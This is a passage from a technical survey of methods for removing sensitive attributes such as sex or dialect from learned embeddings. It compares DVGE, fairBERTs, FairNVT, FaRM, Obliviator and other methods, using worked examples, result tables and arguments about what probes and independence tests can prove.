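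Earlier methods for making VAEs fair tried to confine sex to one or a few coordinates and then delete those coordinates. That works only if the code is disentangled, meaning each coordinate captures only one way the inputs vary. Zhang and colleagues object that real faces vary in more ways than a short code has coordinates, so some coordinates must capture several kinds of variation. Deleting a coordinate that mixes sex with face shape loses both, and the remaining coordinates may still contain hair length or a beard, which are proxies for sex.

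DVGE deletes nothing. It runs as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the inputs, without attribute or task labels, and freeze it.
2. Train a classifier d to predict the sensitive attribute from the code z.
3. Start training the task's head g. At each step, compute the gradients of d's loss and of g's loss with respect to z.
4. Move the code to z′ = z + clip(η₁∇d − η₂∇g) and update g on z′.
5. When training is over, give g the original code z.

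Here ∇d and ∇g are the two gradients, and η₁ and η₂ set their strengths. Adding the ∇d term makes the attribute harder for d to predict, and subtracting the ∇g term makes the task easier for g. The clip function limits how far each coordinate can move. In the experiments on faces, the limit was a tenth of the coordinate's size.

Suppose a qualified male applicant has the code (2, 1). The classifier d is a logistic regression with weights (2, 1) and gives a probability of 0.80 that he is a man. The head g has weights (0.5, 2) and gives a probability of 0.60 that he is qualified. With the logistic loss, the gradients are (−0.4, −0.2) for d and (−0.2, −0.8) for g. If η₁ and η₂ are both 0.5, the combined shift is (−0.1, 0.3), which the cap reduces to (−0.1, 0.1). The new code is (1.9, 1.1), which lowers d's probability to 0.78 and raises g's to 0.64. The second coordinate increased even though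 d uses it to predict sex, because the task depends on it more. A method based on deletion could only have kept that coordinate or dropped it entirely.

Proxies need no separate treatment, because d learns to use features that predict the attribute. If beards help it recognise men, its gradient will have large entries where the code encodes beards. But a classifier need not use every such feature, so the gradient can miss some of the sensitive information in the code, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues conclude. INLP, for example, had to train many classifiers in succession to hide gender. Like the probes that Kumar, Tan and Sharma criticised, d will also use task features that help predict sex. The task gradient offsets this, but if g has already learned to rely on sex, −η₂∇g pushes the code further in that direction.

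Zhang and colleagues compute ∇d for the attribute value that d itself predicts, so they need no attribute labels once d is trained. With the logistic loss, the gradient shrinks as d becomes more certain, so, oddly, the codes that reveal people's sex most clearly are changed the least.

Switching back to unshifted codes in step 5 can also widen the gap between groups if the shift is weak and the code encodes the attribute very clearly. Suppose one coordinate averages 1 for men and −1 for women, with variance 1 within each group, and the training labels are 1 for men and −1 for women. A least-squares head gives the coordinate a weight of 0.5, so its average scores for men and women differ by 1. If the training shifts move both averages halfway to zero, the weight falls to 0.4, and the difference on unshifted codes falls to 0.8. But if the variance within each group is only 0.1, the same shift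 raises the weight from 0.91 to 1.43 and the difference from 1.8 to 2.9, because the head fits the same labels to a smaller signal by weighting it more heavily. It is therefore safer to try several shift strengths and measure the gaps on unshifted codes.

### How well DVGE worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and on South German Credit, a set of records for 1,000 loan applicants. The codes for faces had only ten coordinates. The researchers compared the method with others, including FFVAE and FD-VAE, which delete coordinates, and adversarial training of the encoder. They tried many settings for each method and plotted the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. They measured fairness by the demographic parity gap and by the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in true positive rates.

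The table describes those curves in words. Its fourth column gives the demographic parity gap in the labels, which is the gap a perfect classifier would have.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Task | Gap in the labels | DVGE compared with the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Sex | Oval face | 0.094 | Slightly more accurate than the two deletion methods |
| CelebA | Sex | Attractive | 0.398 | More accurate at almost every demographic parity gap |
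| CelebA | Sex and youth jointly | Attractive | 0.445 | Better overall, but with a narrower lead near a gap of zero |
| Credit | Age | Credit risk | 0.188 | Much more accurate than FFVAE and adversarial training at low demographic parity gaps; about level with FD-VAE |
| Credit | Age and foreign worker jointly | Credit risk | Not given | Large lead on demographic parity, roughly equal on equal opportunity |

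On the credit data with age as the attribute, FFVAE and adversarial training reached smaller equal opportunity gaps than DVGE, but with lower accuracy. That dataset has 1,000 people, which is too few to settle close comparisons. DVGE generally did somewhat better with a disentangled VAE than with an ordinary one, but the two performed similarly on the attractiveness task, which supports the claim that DVGE does not need disentanglement.

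The attractiveness task is a strange target for demographic parity. If a classifier predicts that a share q of a group is attractive and the labeled share is r, it must be wrong about at least |r − q| of the group. The labeled shares for men and women differ by 0.398, so if q is the same for both, their error rates must add up to at least 0.398. The smaller sex makes up about 43 percent of CelebA, so no method with a gap of zero can exceed 83 percent accuracy. The labels are also the annotators' opinions, so lower accuracy against them may not harm anyone.

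Zhang and colleagues tested how much information about sex the shifts removed by setting η₂ to zero and retraining attribute classifiers on the shifted codes. On the disentangled VAE, the best accuracy for sex was 79.8 percent with the original codes, 73.6 percent after deleting the sensitive coordinate, and 73.5 percent with DVGE at η₁ = 0.2. At η₁ = 1 it was 64.8 percent, still well above the roughly 57 percent achieved by always guessing the same sex. On the ordinary VAE, accuracy fell similarly, from 80.4 to 66.8 percent at η₁ = 1.

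However, these classifiers were given codes that exist only during training. The supplier hands out the original codes, which leak as much as before, so DVGE can improve downstream fairness but not representational fairness. Its starting point was also unusually favourable, because sex could be predicted from its ten-number codes with 80 percent accuracy, which means they contained much less information about sex than the embeddings of a modern vision model.

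### Adversarial embeddings as training examples

Edits can also follow the gradient towards unfairness. Adversarial training on embeddings usually starts with a trained classifier, moves the embeddings in the direction that makes it treat the groups less equally, and then retrains its head on the moved embeddings with their correct task labels. The moved embeddings exaggerate the head's mistakes, so retraining pushes it to correct for them.

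*Boosting Demographic Fairness of Face Attribute Classifiers via Latent Adversarial Representations* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) is one of the early applications of adversarial embeddings to faces. A year later, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues appear to count it among methods that create balanced training distributions. If so, the adversarial embeddings are a kind of extra training data rather than a filter applied to every embedding.

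In the later paper, Zeng and colleagues also show that an attacker could easily turn such techniques against a fair classifier. The attacker trains a gender classifier on top of the face encoder and uses it to alter photographs slightly, so that the encoder places smiling men, for example, closer to women. The photographs keep their correct labels and look normal. The researchers added such images to the training data of nearly fair classifiers and retrained only the head. With 5 percent of the training data poisoned, one network's equalized odds gap on the attractiveness task rose from 0.039 to 0.390. A supplier that leaves customers to refit a fair head therefore also relies on their data being clean. The proposed defence trains on deliberately unfair examples while giving each group equal weight. In a test with 10 percent of the data poisoned, it reduced the gap from 0.543 to 0.246.

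### Averaging the embeddings of two people

In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) train a network for the task in the ordinary way, freeze its encoder and retrain only the head. They pair each training example with another that has the same task label but comes from the other group, such as a qualified man with a qualified woman, and give the head the average of the two embeddings. This edit requires no gradient with respect to the embedding. They train the head to predict the average of the probabilities that the original network assigned to the two examples, after making those probabilities less extreme. In use, the head receives unedited embeddings, as in DVGE.

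Averaging alone can leave a linear head as biased as before. If the original head's output is w·z + b, its average output for two people equals its output at their average embedding, so a new linear head could match every target by copying w and b. Real heads convert scores into probabilities and may have several layers, so the copy would not match exactly, but the linear case shows why the method's other loss term matters. This term penalises changes in the head's output along the line between the two people's embeddings. For a linear head, it is proportional to |w·(z₁ − z₂)|, the size of the difference between the man's score and the woman's. Du and colleagues adjust the weight on this term to trade accuracy against fairness.

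One of their tests used the Medical Expenditure dataset, where the task is to predict who will use a lot of medical care and the groups are white and non-white people. Accuracy fell from 86.2 to 83.9 percent. The ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions rose from 0.866 to 0.964, where 1 is parity, and the summed difference in true and false positive rates fell from 0.210 to 0.099. On CelebA, where the task was to predict wavy hair, retraining only the last layer gave a ratio of 0.966, but accuracy was only 64.1 percent. Tang and colleagues report that a modern vision model with no fairness intervention is about 84 percent accurate on the same task.

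The pairing requires knowing everyone's group, and Du and colleagues try to avoid this requirement. They deliberately train an additional network to be more biased. Its loss multiplies the usual gradient for each example by p^q, where p is the network's probability for the correct label. With q = 0.6, an example with p = 0.9 has weight 0.94 and one with p = 0.2 has weight 0.38, so training reinforces patterns the network already learns easily, which often include the bias. Among people with a favourable label, the method then assigns those with confident predictions to the privileged group and the others to the unprivileged group. For unfavourable labels it does the reverse.

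These guesses helped, but less than the drop in the summed difference from 0.210 to 0.099 suggests. Group labels assigned at random still lowered the difference to 0.163, about two-fifths of the improvement. Random pairs often contain one person from each group anyway. True group labels improved the results by a further 10 percent on average across the datasets. Du and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold by measuring fairness on validation data, which requires some attribute labels.

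The difference between the two groups' losses also has a proven upper bound, which is proportional to the largest difference between the probabilities that the original network assigns to members of the two groups. The bound is therefore small only if the original network already treated the groups much alike.

### Learned perturbations for text

In *fairBERTs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) replace the gradient step with a trained generator network, which they apply to BERT and its 2019 successor RoBERTa. The generator takes the hidden states of all the words in a text and outputs a perturbation δ, which is added to the single vector that the head uses for classification. From this sum, a discriminator predicts the sensitive attribute and the head predicts the task label. The generator is trained to make the discriminator's predictions inaccurate while keeping the head's accurate. Li and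 colleagues also extend the training data with copies of texts in which gendered words are swapped.

They tested this on toxicity detection in online comments, using the gender mentioned in each comment as the sensitive attribute. The training set had a strong built-in bias, with women mentioned in 87 percent of the toxic comments and 16 percent of the harmless ones. The test set was balanced.

| Model for toxicity detection | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
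|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.3% | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| BERT, gendered words masked in training and use | 89.1% | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| fairBERTs without swapped words | 92.9% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| fairBERTs | 90.7% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary BERT with δ added | 90.7% | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| RoBERTa | 92.0% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Ordinary RoBERTa with δ added | 90.5% | 0.052 | 0.043 |

Without swapped words, fairBERTs matched the gaps of the masked model and kept almost all of BERT's accuracy. This is a good result, though masking is a crude method to compare against. The evidence that gender is gone from the vectors is weaker. Li and colleagues show two-dimensional plots in which the points for men and women mix, but groups that overlap in such a plot can still be easy to separate in the full vectors. A newly trained probe may also recover gender even when the discriminator that the generator trained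 against cannot.

The rows with δ added come from a test of whether the edit works on another model. Li and colleagues took the trained generator's perturbations for each text and added them to the vectors of conventionally trained models. The demographic parity gap fell by about half in both. This is useful to a firm that already runs a biased toxicity filter and does not want to replace it. But the experiment used the same task and data the generator was trained on, so it does not test transfer to a second task.

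### Noise on a sensitive branch

Tang and colleagues' FairNVT adds two sets of small modules to the frozen encoder. One set produces a task embedding, and the other produces a sensitive embedding trained to predict the attribute. Further loss terms push the two embeddings to be at right angles and make the task embedding less dependent on the attribute. The method caps the length of the sensitive embedding, adds Gaussian noise to it, and joins it to the task embedding. The prediction head uses the joined vector, and a final loss term penalises the demographic parity gap in its predictions. Unlike DVGE, FairNVT perturbs the vectors during use as well as in training.

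On CelebA, with smiling as the task and sex as the attribute, accuracy rose from 89.6 to 93.1 percent and the demographic parity gap fell from 16.4 to 9.1 percentage points. Much of the fairness improvement came from the final penalty, since a version with only the task modules and that penalty had a gap of 11.1 points and an accuracy of 91.4 percent. With big nose as the task and age as the attribute, this simpler version was fairer than the full method, with a demographic parity gap of 22.2 points against 22.9 and an equal opportunity gap of 11.6 against 17.3. The full method was more accurate, at 83.4 percent against 80.7. The noise and the separate branches therefore seem to help mostly with accuracy.

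For smiling and sex, the leakage measured on the joined vector is too low. A probe could predict sex from the sensitive embedding with 99 percent accuracy before the noise and 52 percent after it, and accuracy on the joined vector was also 52 percent. But the joined vector contains the whole task embedding, and a probe given only that embedding reached 68 percent according to the paper's table and about 80 percent according to its text. A probe on the joined vector could do at least as well by ignoring the noisy half, so the one that scored 52 percent must have failed to find information that was there. Probes with up to ten hidden layers did no better, so a larger network is not enough to fix this.

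The noise also offers little protection when someone can request the same embedding repeatedly. Averaging k noisy copies divides the variance of the noise by k. Tang and colleagues' probe predicted sex with 92.5 percent accuracy from the average of 50 copies. A supplier could block the simplest version of this attack by returning the same noisy vector each time someone submits the same photograph.

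### What each method requires, and whether its edit can be reused

All four methods use task labels, so a supplier cannot finish the job before it knows what its customers want to predict.

| Method | Attribute labels | Access to the encoder | For a second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVGE | To train the attribute classifier | Embeddings only | Keep the encoder and the attribute classifier; train a new head with shifted codes |
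| Representation Neutralization | Optional for training, needed to check fairness | Embeddings, and a first head trained on the task | Form new pairs and train both heads again |
| fairBERTs | To train the discriminator | Hidden states of all words | Train the generator again, since it learned to preserve the first task |
| FairNVT | To train the sensitive branch and for the loss terms | Ability to insert modules into every layer | Train new modules and a new head |

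DVGE comes closest to serving several customers. In the résumé example, the supplier could train the attribute classifier once and send it to the hospital, the bank and the agency along with the embeddings. Each customer could then train a fairer head without knowing any applicant's sex. However, every customer would also receive a working tool for guessing applicants' sex. The arrangement also depends on the customers' cooperation. The hospital could skip the shifts and train an ordinary head on the same codes, and that head could still use information about sex.

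None of the four papers tests whether an edit fitted for one task makes an ordinary head for another task fairer. Zhang and colleagues used the same face encoder for three experiments, but trained each head with its own perturbations. Tang and colleagues warn that FairNVT's task embedding may not be reliable as a debiased embedding for other tasks.

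## Can an attribute hidden in non-linear form be removed?

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each of which is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Men have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the product z₁z₂ is 1 for men and −1 for women. Both groups average (0, 0), so the embedding linearly guards sex and LEACE would leave it unchanged. But a network with two hidden units can predict sex perfectly. One unit computes max(0, z₁ + z₂) and the other computes max(0, −z₁ − z₂). Their sum is 2 for every man and 0 for every woman.

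A head can use the same pattern. If the hospital recommends everyone whose z₁ + z₂ exceeds 1, it recommends half of the men and none of the women. Inspecting z₁ and z₂ separately would not reveal the pattern, because each has the same distribution in both groups.

Real embeddings also contain a lot of information in non-linear form. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, trained a small network to predict gender from BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies. It was right 99.6 percent of the time before INLP and 94.9 percent after. Small networks also recover most attributes after LEACE.

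### Two early warnings

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic attributes from the embedding. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings predicted the attributes clearly better than chance. The encoder had learned to defeat the original adversary without removing the information.

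In later experiments, adversarial training left much of the information about a writer's dialect recoverable. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi fine-tuned BERT to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, then trained new probes to predict the writer's dialect. They scored the probes by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The probes scored 28.7 points above a constant guess without any protection, and 21.7 points above it after adversarial training.

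Gonen and Goldberg used a simpler test, clustering, to show that debiased words still grouped by gender. But passing this test is weak evidence that gender has been removed. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi sorted GloVe vectors into two clusters, the agreement between clusters and gender fell from 99.9 percent to 0.31 percent after INLP, yet a neural probe still predicted gender from the edited vectors with 86.3 percent accuracy.

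### Adding features and erasing among them

If linear erasure misses the product z₁z₂, one remedy is to add the product as a third coordinate and then erase linearly. In the space of (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂), sex is the last coordinate, and a projection can delete it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* applies this idea to R-LACE, and Shao, Ziser and Cohen apply it to SAL. The list of added features may be very long or infinite, so the methods use a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that gives the dot product of two people's feature vectors without computing the features. In this example, k(z, z′) = z₁z₁′ + z₂z₂′ + z₁z₂z₁′z₂′.

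The remedy fails in this example because deleting the third coordinate leaves (z₁, z₂), and anyone can multiply those two numbers again. The edit hides sex only from predictors that are linear in the chosen features, but an attacker can use another kernel or a neural network. Akbari and colleagues point out that linear erasure among the features would make them independent of the attribute only if the feature vectors were roughly normally distributed. For normal distributions, zero covariance implies independence.

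### Spreading each group out

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's own method, FaRM (for fairness-aware rate maximization), uses a quantity from data compression. It estimates how many bits per person it takes to store a set of embeddings to within a precision ε:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²)·S),

where d is the number of coordinates and S is the average of the matrix zzᵀ. R is small if the embeddings point in only a few directions and large if they spread over many. Rᶜ is the same quantity computed within each group and then averaged, with larger groups counting for more.

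In FaRM, a supplier that does not know the task trains a network to maximise R + Rᶜ, with all output vectors scaled to the same length. R measures how spread out the whole set is, and raising it preserves information. Rᶜ measures the spread within each group, and raising it makes members of the same group less alike. If the task is known, FaRM trains the encoder and the head together and adds a reward for a high Rᶜ − R. This spreads out each group while keeping the whole set compact, so the groups have to overlap. Without a task, that reward badly damages the embeddings. On GloVe it reduced the gender probe's accuracy to 49.8 percent, but it also collapsed the 300-dimensional vectors into two dimensions.

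FaRM detects the pattern in the four-point example because the off-diagonal entries of S are 1 for men and −1 for women. But R and Rᶜ depend only on S. If men are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and women at (−1, 0) and (0, −1), S is the same for both groups, and R and Rᶜ are as large as they can be for vectors of length one. Yet z₁ + z₂ is positive for every man and negative for every woman, so a perfect FaRM score does not guarantee even linear guardedness. The evidence for the method comes from probes instead.

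The table gives results for the version that ignores the task. The tweet experiment is the one on dialect and mood from the INLP paper, and the percentages in its rows are the share of happy tweets that are written in African American English.

| Data | Leakage: before | INLP | FaRM | Task accuracy: before | INLP | FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (gender; profession) | 99.6% | 94.9% | 55.6% | 80.9% | 77.8% | 55.8% |
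| Tweets, 50% (dialect; mood) | 87.7% | 69.5% | 54.2% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Tweets, 80% (dialect; mood) | 87.4% | 69.9% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 64.5% | 63.5% |

On the biographies, FaRM reduced the gender probe's accuracy to nearly the 53.9 percent achieved by always guessing the same gender, but profession accuracy fell by 25 points. When dialect and mood were unrelated, accuracy fell by less than one point. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute the loss on the biographies to the correlation between gender and profession. That correlation can explain only part of the loss, since later methods lose much less on the same dataset. FaRM also made the word vectors worse in general. Their agreement with human judgements of similarity fell from 0.374 to 0.242 on the test where INLP had improved it.

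### Moving whole groups onto each other

If the embeddings of men and women had exactly the same distribution, no probe of any kind could do better than a constant guess. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, pursue this with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. With two groups, the method works roughly as follows:

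1. Split the embeddings in the fitting data by group.
2. Match men with women so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible.
3. Average the embeddings of each pair, weighted by the sizes of the groups. These averages form a compromise distribution between the two groups.
4. Move each group's embeddings onto the compromise distribution, again by the cheapest route.
5. For a new person, average the new positions of people in the same group whose original embeddings were similar.

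A supplier can also stop partway and mix the old and new positions, trading fairness against accuracy.

In the four-point example, each man is equally far from both women. Matching (1, 1) with (1, −1) and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1) moves everyone to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), which hides sex and preserves z₁. The other matching preserves z₂ and destroys z₁. If z₁ took the values 2 and −2, the first matching would move the points less. Minimizing distance therefore preserves the coordinate that varies more, whether or not the task needs it.

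The fifth step requires knowing each new person's group, which is a serious drawback for an employer. The match between groups is also exact only on the fitting data. For new people, it depends on how well the fitting data represent the population, which can improve very slowly with sample size in high dimensions. According to a bound that Li and colleagues cite, halving the squared distance between the sample and the population could take 2⁶⁴ times as many people when embeddings have 128 numbers. Real embeddings probably do better than this worst case because their coordinates are strongly related.

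Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of face photographs, one with 128-number embeddings and the other with 512-number embeddings from CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for images and text. In two-dimensional plots, the groups mixed after the edit but remained visibly separate after a competing method that corrects each coordinate separately, as expected from the four-point example. As with fairBERTs, the plots are weak evidence of complete removal. Akbari and colleagues avoid such plots because they often distort distances.

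### Penalising every smooth form of dependence

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, does not need a new person's group. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In the four-point example, sex has no covariance with z₁ or z₂ but does have covariance with their product. HSIC covers a very large family of such functions of the embedding, gives smooth functions more weight than jagged ones, and adds up their squared covariances with functions of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent. For n people, the estimate is

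HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH).

K is a table of the similarity between each pair of people's embeddings, L is the same kind of table for their attribute values, and multiplying by H subtracts averages. The result is large if people with similar embeddings tend to be the same sex.

Kernelized erasure also uses a family of functions, but it applies them to the original embedding. Obliviator applies them to the edited embedding, which is what an attacker would have. This makes the problem harder, and it has no closed-form solution. Obliviator approaches it by repeating two steps:

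1. Train a small network whose output has low HSIC with the attribute but high HSIC with the original embedding, with the network's input and, if the supplier has them, with the task labels.
2. Consider all smooth functions of that output that have no covariance with the attribute. Choose the ones that covary most with the information worth keeping, and use their values as the input to the next round.

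The repetition matters, because when Akbari and colleagues tried to do the whole removal with one network, leakage fell at first and then oscillated without reaching chance, even with four hidden layers. The last part of the removal is the slowest. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the gender probes' accuracy from 99.4 to 70 percent and 324 seconds to lower it from 60 percent to chance.

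### Rebuilding the embedding from what is left

Simai and colleagues keep HSIC for removing the attribute but use a different criterion for what to preserve. An encoder turns the original embedding z into an edited one, v. A decoder receives v together with the attribute a and tries to rebuild z. Training minimises

average of ‖z − decoder(v, a)‖² + λ · HSIC(v, a),

where λ sets the strength of the removal. Because the decoder receives a person's sex separately, v does not need to contain it. Customers receive v and never need the decoder.

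An identity from information theory explains why this should preserve as much as possible. Let I(z; v) be the number of bits of information that v gives about z, and let H(z | a) be the number of bits it takes to describe z to someone who knows a. If v is computed from z and is independent of a, then

I(z; v) = H(z | a) − H(z | v, a).

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is zero if the decoder can rebuild z perfectly, and v then retains as much information about z as any embedding independent of the attribute can. In the four-point example, describing z takes two bits, or one bit if the sex is known, so v can retain at most one bit. Setting v = z₁ reaches this limit, because the decoder can recover z₂ as a·z₁, where a is 1 for men and −1 for women.

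Setting v = z₂ works just as well by this measure. But z₁ and z₂ are independent, so a hospital that needs z₁ would learn nothing about it from z₂. The theorem concerns only the number of bits that survive, so it cannot ensure that they are the ones a task needs.

The identity also covers only the ideal case of perfect reconstruction and exact independence. The full theory further assumes that everything in the embedding apart from the attribute is independent of it. This assumption fails if the women in the data have more nursing experience than the men. Simai and colleagues tested such dependence by simulating embeddings made from an attribute and three other factors, one of which they made increasingly dependent on the attribute. As the dependence grew, leakage stayed at chance and the dependent factor became harder to recover from the edited embeddings, while the other two remained almost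 fully recoverable. This is the best one could hope for, since retaining the dependent factor would reveal the attribute.

### What removal costs in task accuracy

Simai and colleagues applied both 2026 methods to the same biographies and measured leakage with the same probe, a network with five hidden layers. The table compares profession accuracy at about the same leakage. Always guessing the same gender is right 53.7 percent of the time. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without access to profession labels, which the reconstruction method never uses.

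| Encoder | Gender probe | Profession accuracy, unedited | Obliviator | Reconstruction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | Not given | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

The reconstruction method loses 6 to 9 points on BERT and DeepSeek. It appears to lose only 2 on Llama, but there the probe still predicts gender 9 points better than a constant guess. On tweets, with dialect as the attribute, the method also did at least as well as Obliviator. These differences are large and the conditions were matched, but the inventors of one method ran the other and reported the best of five training runs for every method, so an independent comparison might find a smaller gap. All four encoders date from 2024 or earlier.

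Comparing figures across papers can be misleading when the papers use different probes. On the tweets with the 80 percent imbalance, Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator leaves 57.8 percent accuracy on mood when dialect leakage is 55 percent. FaRM's figures look better, with 63.5 percent accuracy on mood and 52.1 percent dialect leakage. But the FaRM experiment used a standard small network as its probe, whereas Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among ten probes, three of them neural networks and seven support vector machines (another kind of non-linear classifier).

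Whether an attribute appears to have been removed can depend on the probe. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that after FaRM was applied to BERT models fine-tuned on tweets, dialect probes scored at most 0.3 F1 points above a constant guess. When Akbari and colleagues tested fine-tuned models with their stronger probes, the best of Obliviator's competitors, which included FaRM, still left dialect accuracy 12 to 13 points above chance.

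Akbari and colleagues also found that Obliviator reduces accuracy less on DeepSeek's embeddings than on BERT's. When it could use profession labels, it hid gender in DeepSeek's embeddings with only a mild loss of accuracy. They suggest that the trade-off between hiding gender and preserving accuracy reflects what a particular encoder has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. This can be only partly right, because the men and women in the data have different mixes of professions, so demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable however good the encoder is.

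### What a failed probe can show

A probe that predicts the attribute for new people proves that the information is in the embeddings, but a probe can fail even when the information is there, because of the kind of model, how it was trained, or how many people it was trained on. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, neural probes failed to learn gender information that was present in the embeddings. They performed at chance, while a support vector machine predicted gender from the same embeddings with about 80 percent accuracy. After the researchers compressed the embeddings, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine.

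Using several kinds of probe reduces the risk of missing information that remains. On tweets edited with the reconstruction method, always guessing the same dialect is right 50.1 percent of the time. A neural network reached 52.9 percent, while a simple rule that looks up the most similar tweets reached 57.3 percent. Simai and colleagues had chosen their main probe because it was the strongest in a search, so even a carefully chosen probe can miss information that a much simpler method finds.

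A statistical test of independence doesn't require picking a classifier. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on new tweets, recomputed it after each of 500 random shuffles of the dialect labels, and checked whether the real value was unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. They repeated this on 20 separate samples. If the embedding and dialect were independent, about one of the 20 would fail the test by chance.

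| Embeddings of tweets | Failures with 1,000 tweets | With 2,000 | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reconstruction method, mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Reconstruction method, mood task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The edit greatly weakened the dependence but did not remove it. Anyone with enough labelled tweets can detect what remains, but a supplier that had tested only 1,000 tweets would have missed it.

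Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak for a few people. Suppose an edited embedding reveals sex with certainty for 2 percent of applicants and not at all for the rest. If there are as many men as women, the best possible probe is right only 51 percent of the time.

Akbari and colleagues add a stricter check, which is whether a probe can correctly classify even the people it was trained on. A network can make probes fail on new people by mixing the embeddings of men and women in a complicated but reversible way, without making them overlap. A probe can then still easily memorise which people in its training data are men and which are women, which would be impossible if the embeddings of the two groups coincided. As Obliviator proceeded, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance. This is better evidence than failure on new people alone, but it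 covers only one kind of network.

No finite set of probes can prove that an attribute has been removed. We can extend the four-point example to 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, whose product gives a person's sex. Any 19 of the numbers reveal nothing about sex, so a probe that ignores even one must fail, while someone who knows the rule is always right. HSIC would be above zero, but the rule is so far from smooth that the estimate could be too small to detect in a realistic sample. Akbari and colleagues assume that real dependence is smooth enough to detect. That is plausible for an encoder's original embeddings, but less certain after an edit trained to remove the smooth part of the dependence.

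## Does removing the attribute guarantee fair predictions?

If an edit makes the embedding z independent of a sensitive attribute, every head that uses only z satisfies demographic parity. A head that answers yes or no recommends everyone whose embedding lies in some set S. Independence means that, for every set S, the share of men with embeddings in S equals the share of women, so the head recommends men and women at the same rate. The argument doesn't use task labels, so it holds for the hospital, the bank and the recruitment agency. It also applies to each class of a head with several classes.

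If the embeddings are not fully independent of gender, the guarantee weakens only gradually. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show that no head's demographic parity gap can exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings. That distance is the largest difference, over all sets of embeddings, between the share of men and the share of women whose embeddings fall in the set. If there are as many men as women, the best possible probe for gender has accuracy ½ + ½·(distance), so if its accuracy is 55 percent, no head can have a gap above 0.10.

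Nobody knows how accurate the best possible probe is. A real probe gives only a lower bound on the largest possible gap, because someone could use the probe itself as a head. After Simai and colleagues' edit, a simple look-up rule still identified the dialect of tweets with 57.3 percent accuracy, so a head with a gap of about 0.15 must exist.

The guarantee also requires that the head receive only the embedding. In the four-point example, with men at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and women at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), z₁ and z₂ are each independent of sex. If the supplier provides only z₁ but the hospital's own records contain z₂, a head that receives both can recommend every man and no woman. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove more generally that two sets of features can each permit no gap but together permit the largest gap possible.

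### Parity without equalized odds

Suppose that 60 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women who apply to the hospital are qualified. These shares are called base rates. A head with equalized odds has the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f in both groups, so it recommends a share f + 0.6(t − f) of the men and f + 0.2(t − f) of the women. The difference is 0.4(t − f). Complete removal of the attribute guarantees demographic parity, which requires this difference to be zero. Then t equals f, and the head recommends qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. When base rates differ, therefore, no useful head can have equalized odds after complete removal.

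Even when base rates are equal, removing the attribute doesn't guarantee equalized odds. An example from He et al. adapts easily to hiring. Suppose half of each sex is qualified, and the embedding is a single number, which is 1 for qualified women and unqualified men and 0 for everyone else. This number is independent of sex. A head that recommends everyone with a 1 selects half of each sex, but it selects all of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. A hospital that wants good nurses would have no reason to train this head, since the number alone doesn't predict qualification, but the embedding doesn't prevent it from doing so.

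If the embedding is independent of sex and also determines the task label exactly, any head trained on it satisfies equalized odds. The embedding and the label are then jointly independent of sex, so the head's predictions have the same distribution for men and women who are qualified, and also for those who are not. *Fair Representation* (2021) extends this reasoning to seven measures of group fairness and offers approximate guarantees when the conditions hold only approximately. The exact version requires equal base rates, because the label depends only on the embedding, which has the same distribution in both groups.

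### Thresholds and several classes after a linear edit

Linear edits are not designed to make embeddings independent of the attribute, so they give a weaker guarantee. *LEACE* lists "statistical parity" for every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to linear guardedness, but this means only that average scores are equal across groups. In the earlier example with a few extreme values, a linearly guarded embedding still allowed a gap of 0.80 between groups when a head applied a threshold to its scores.

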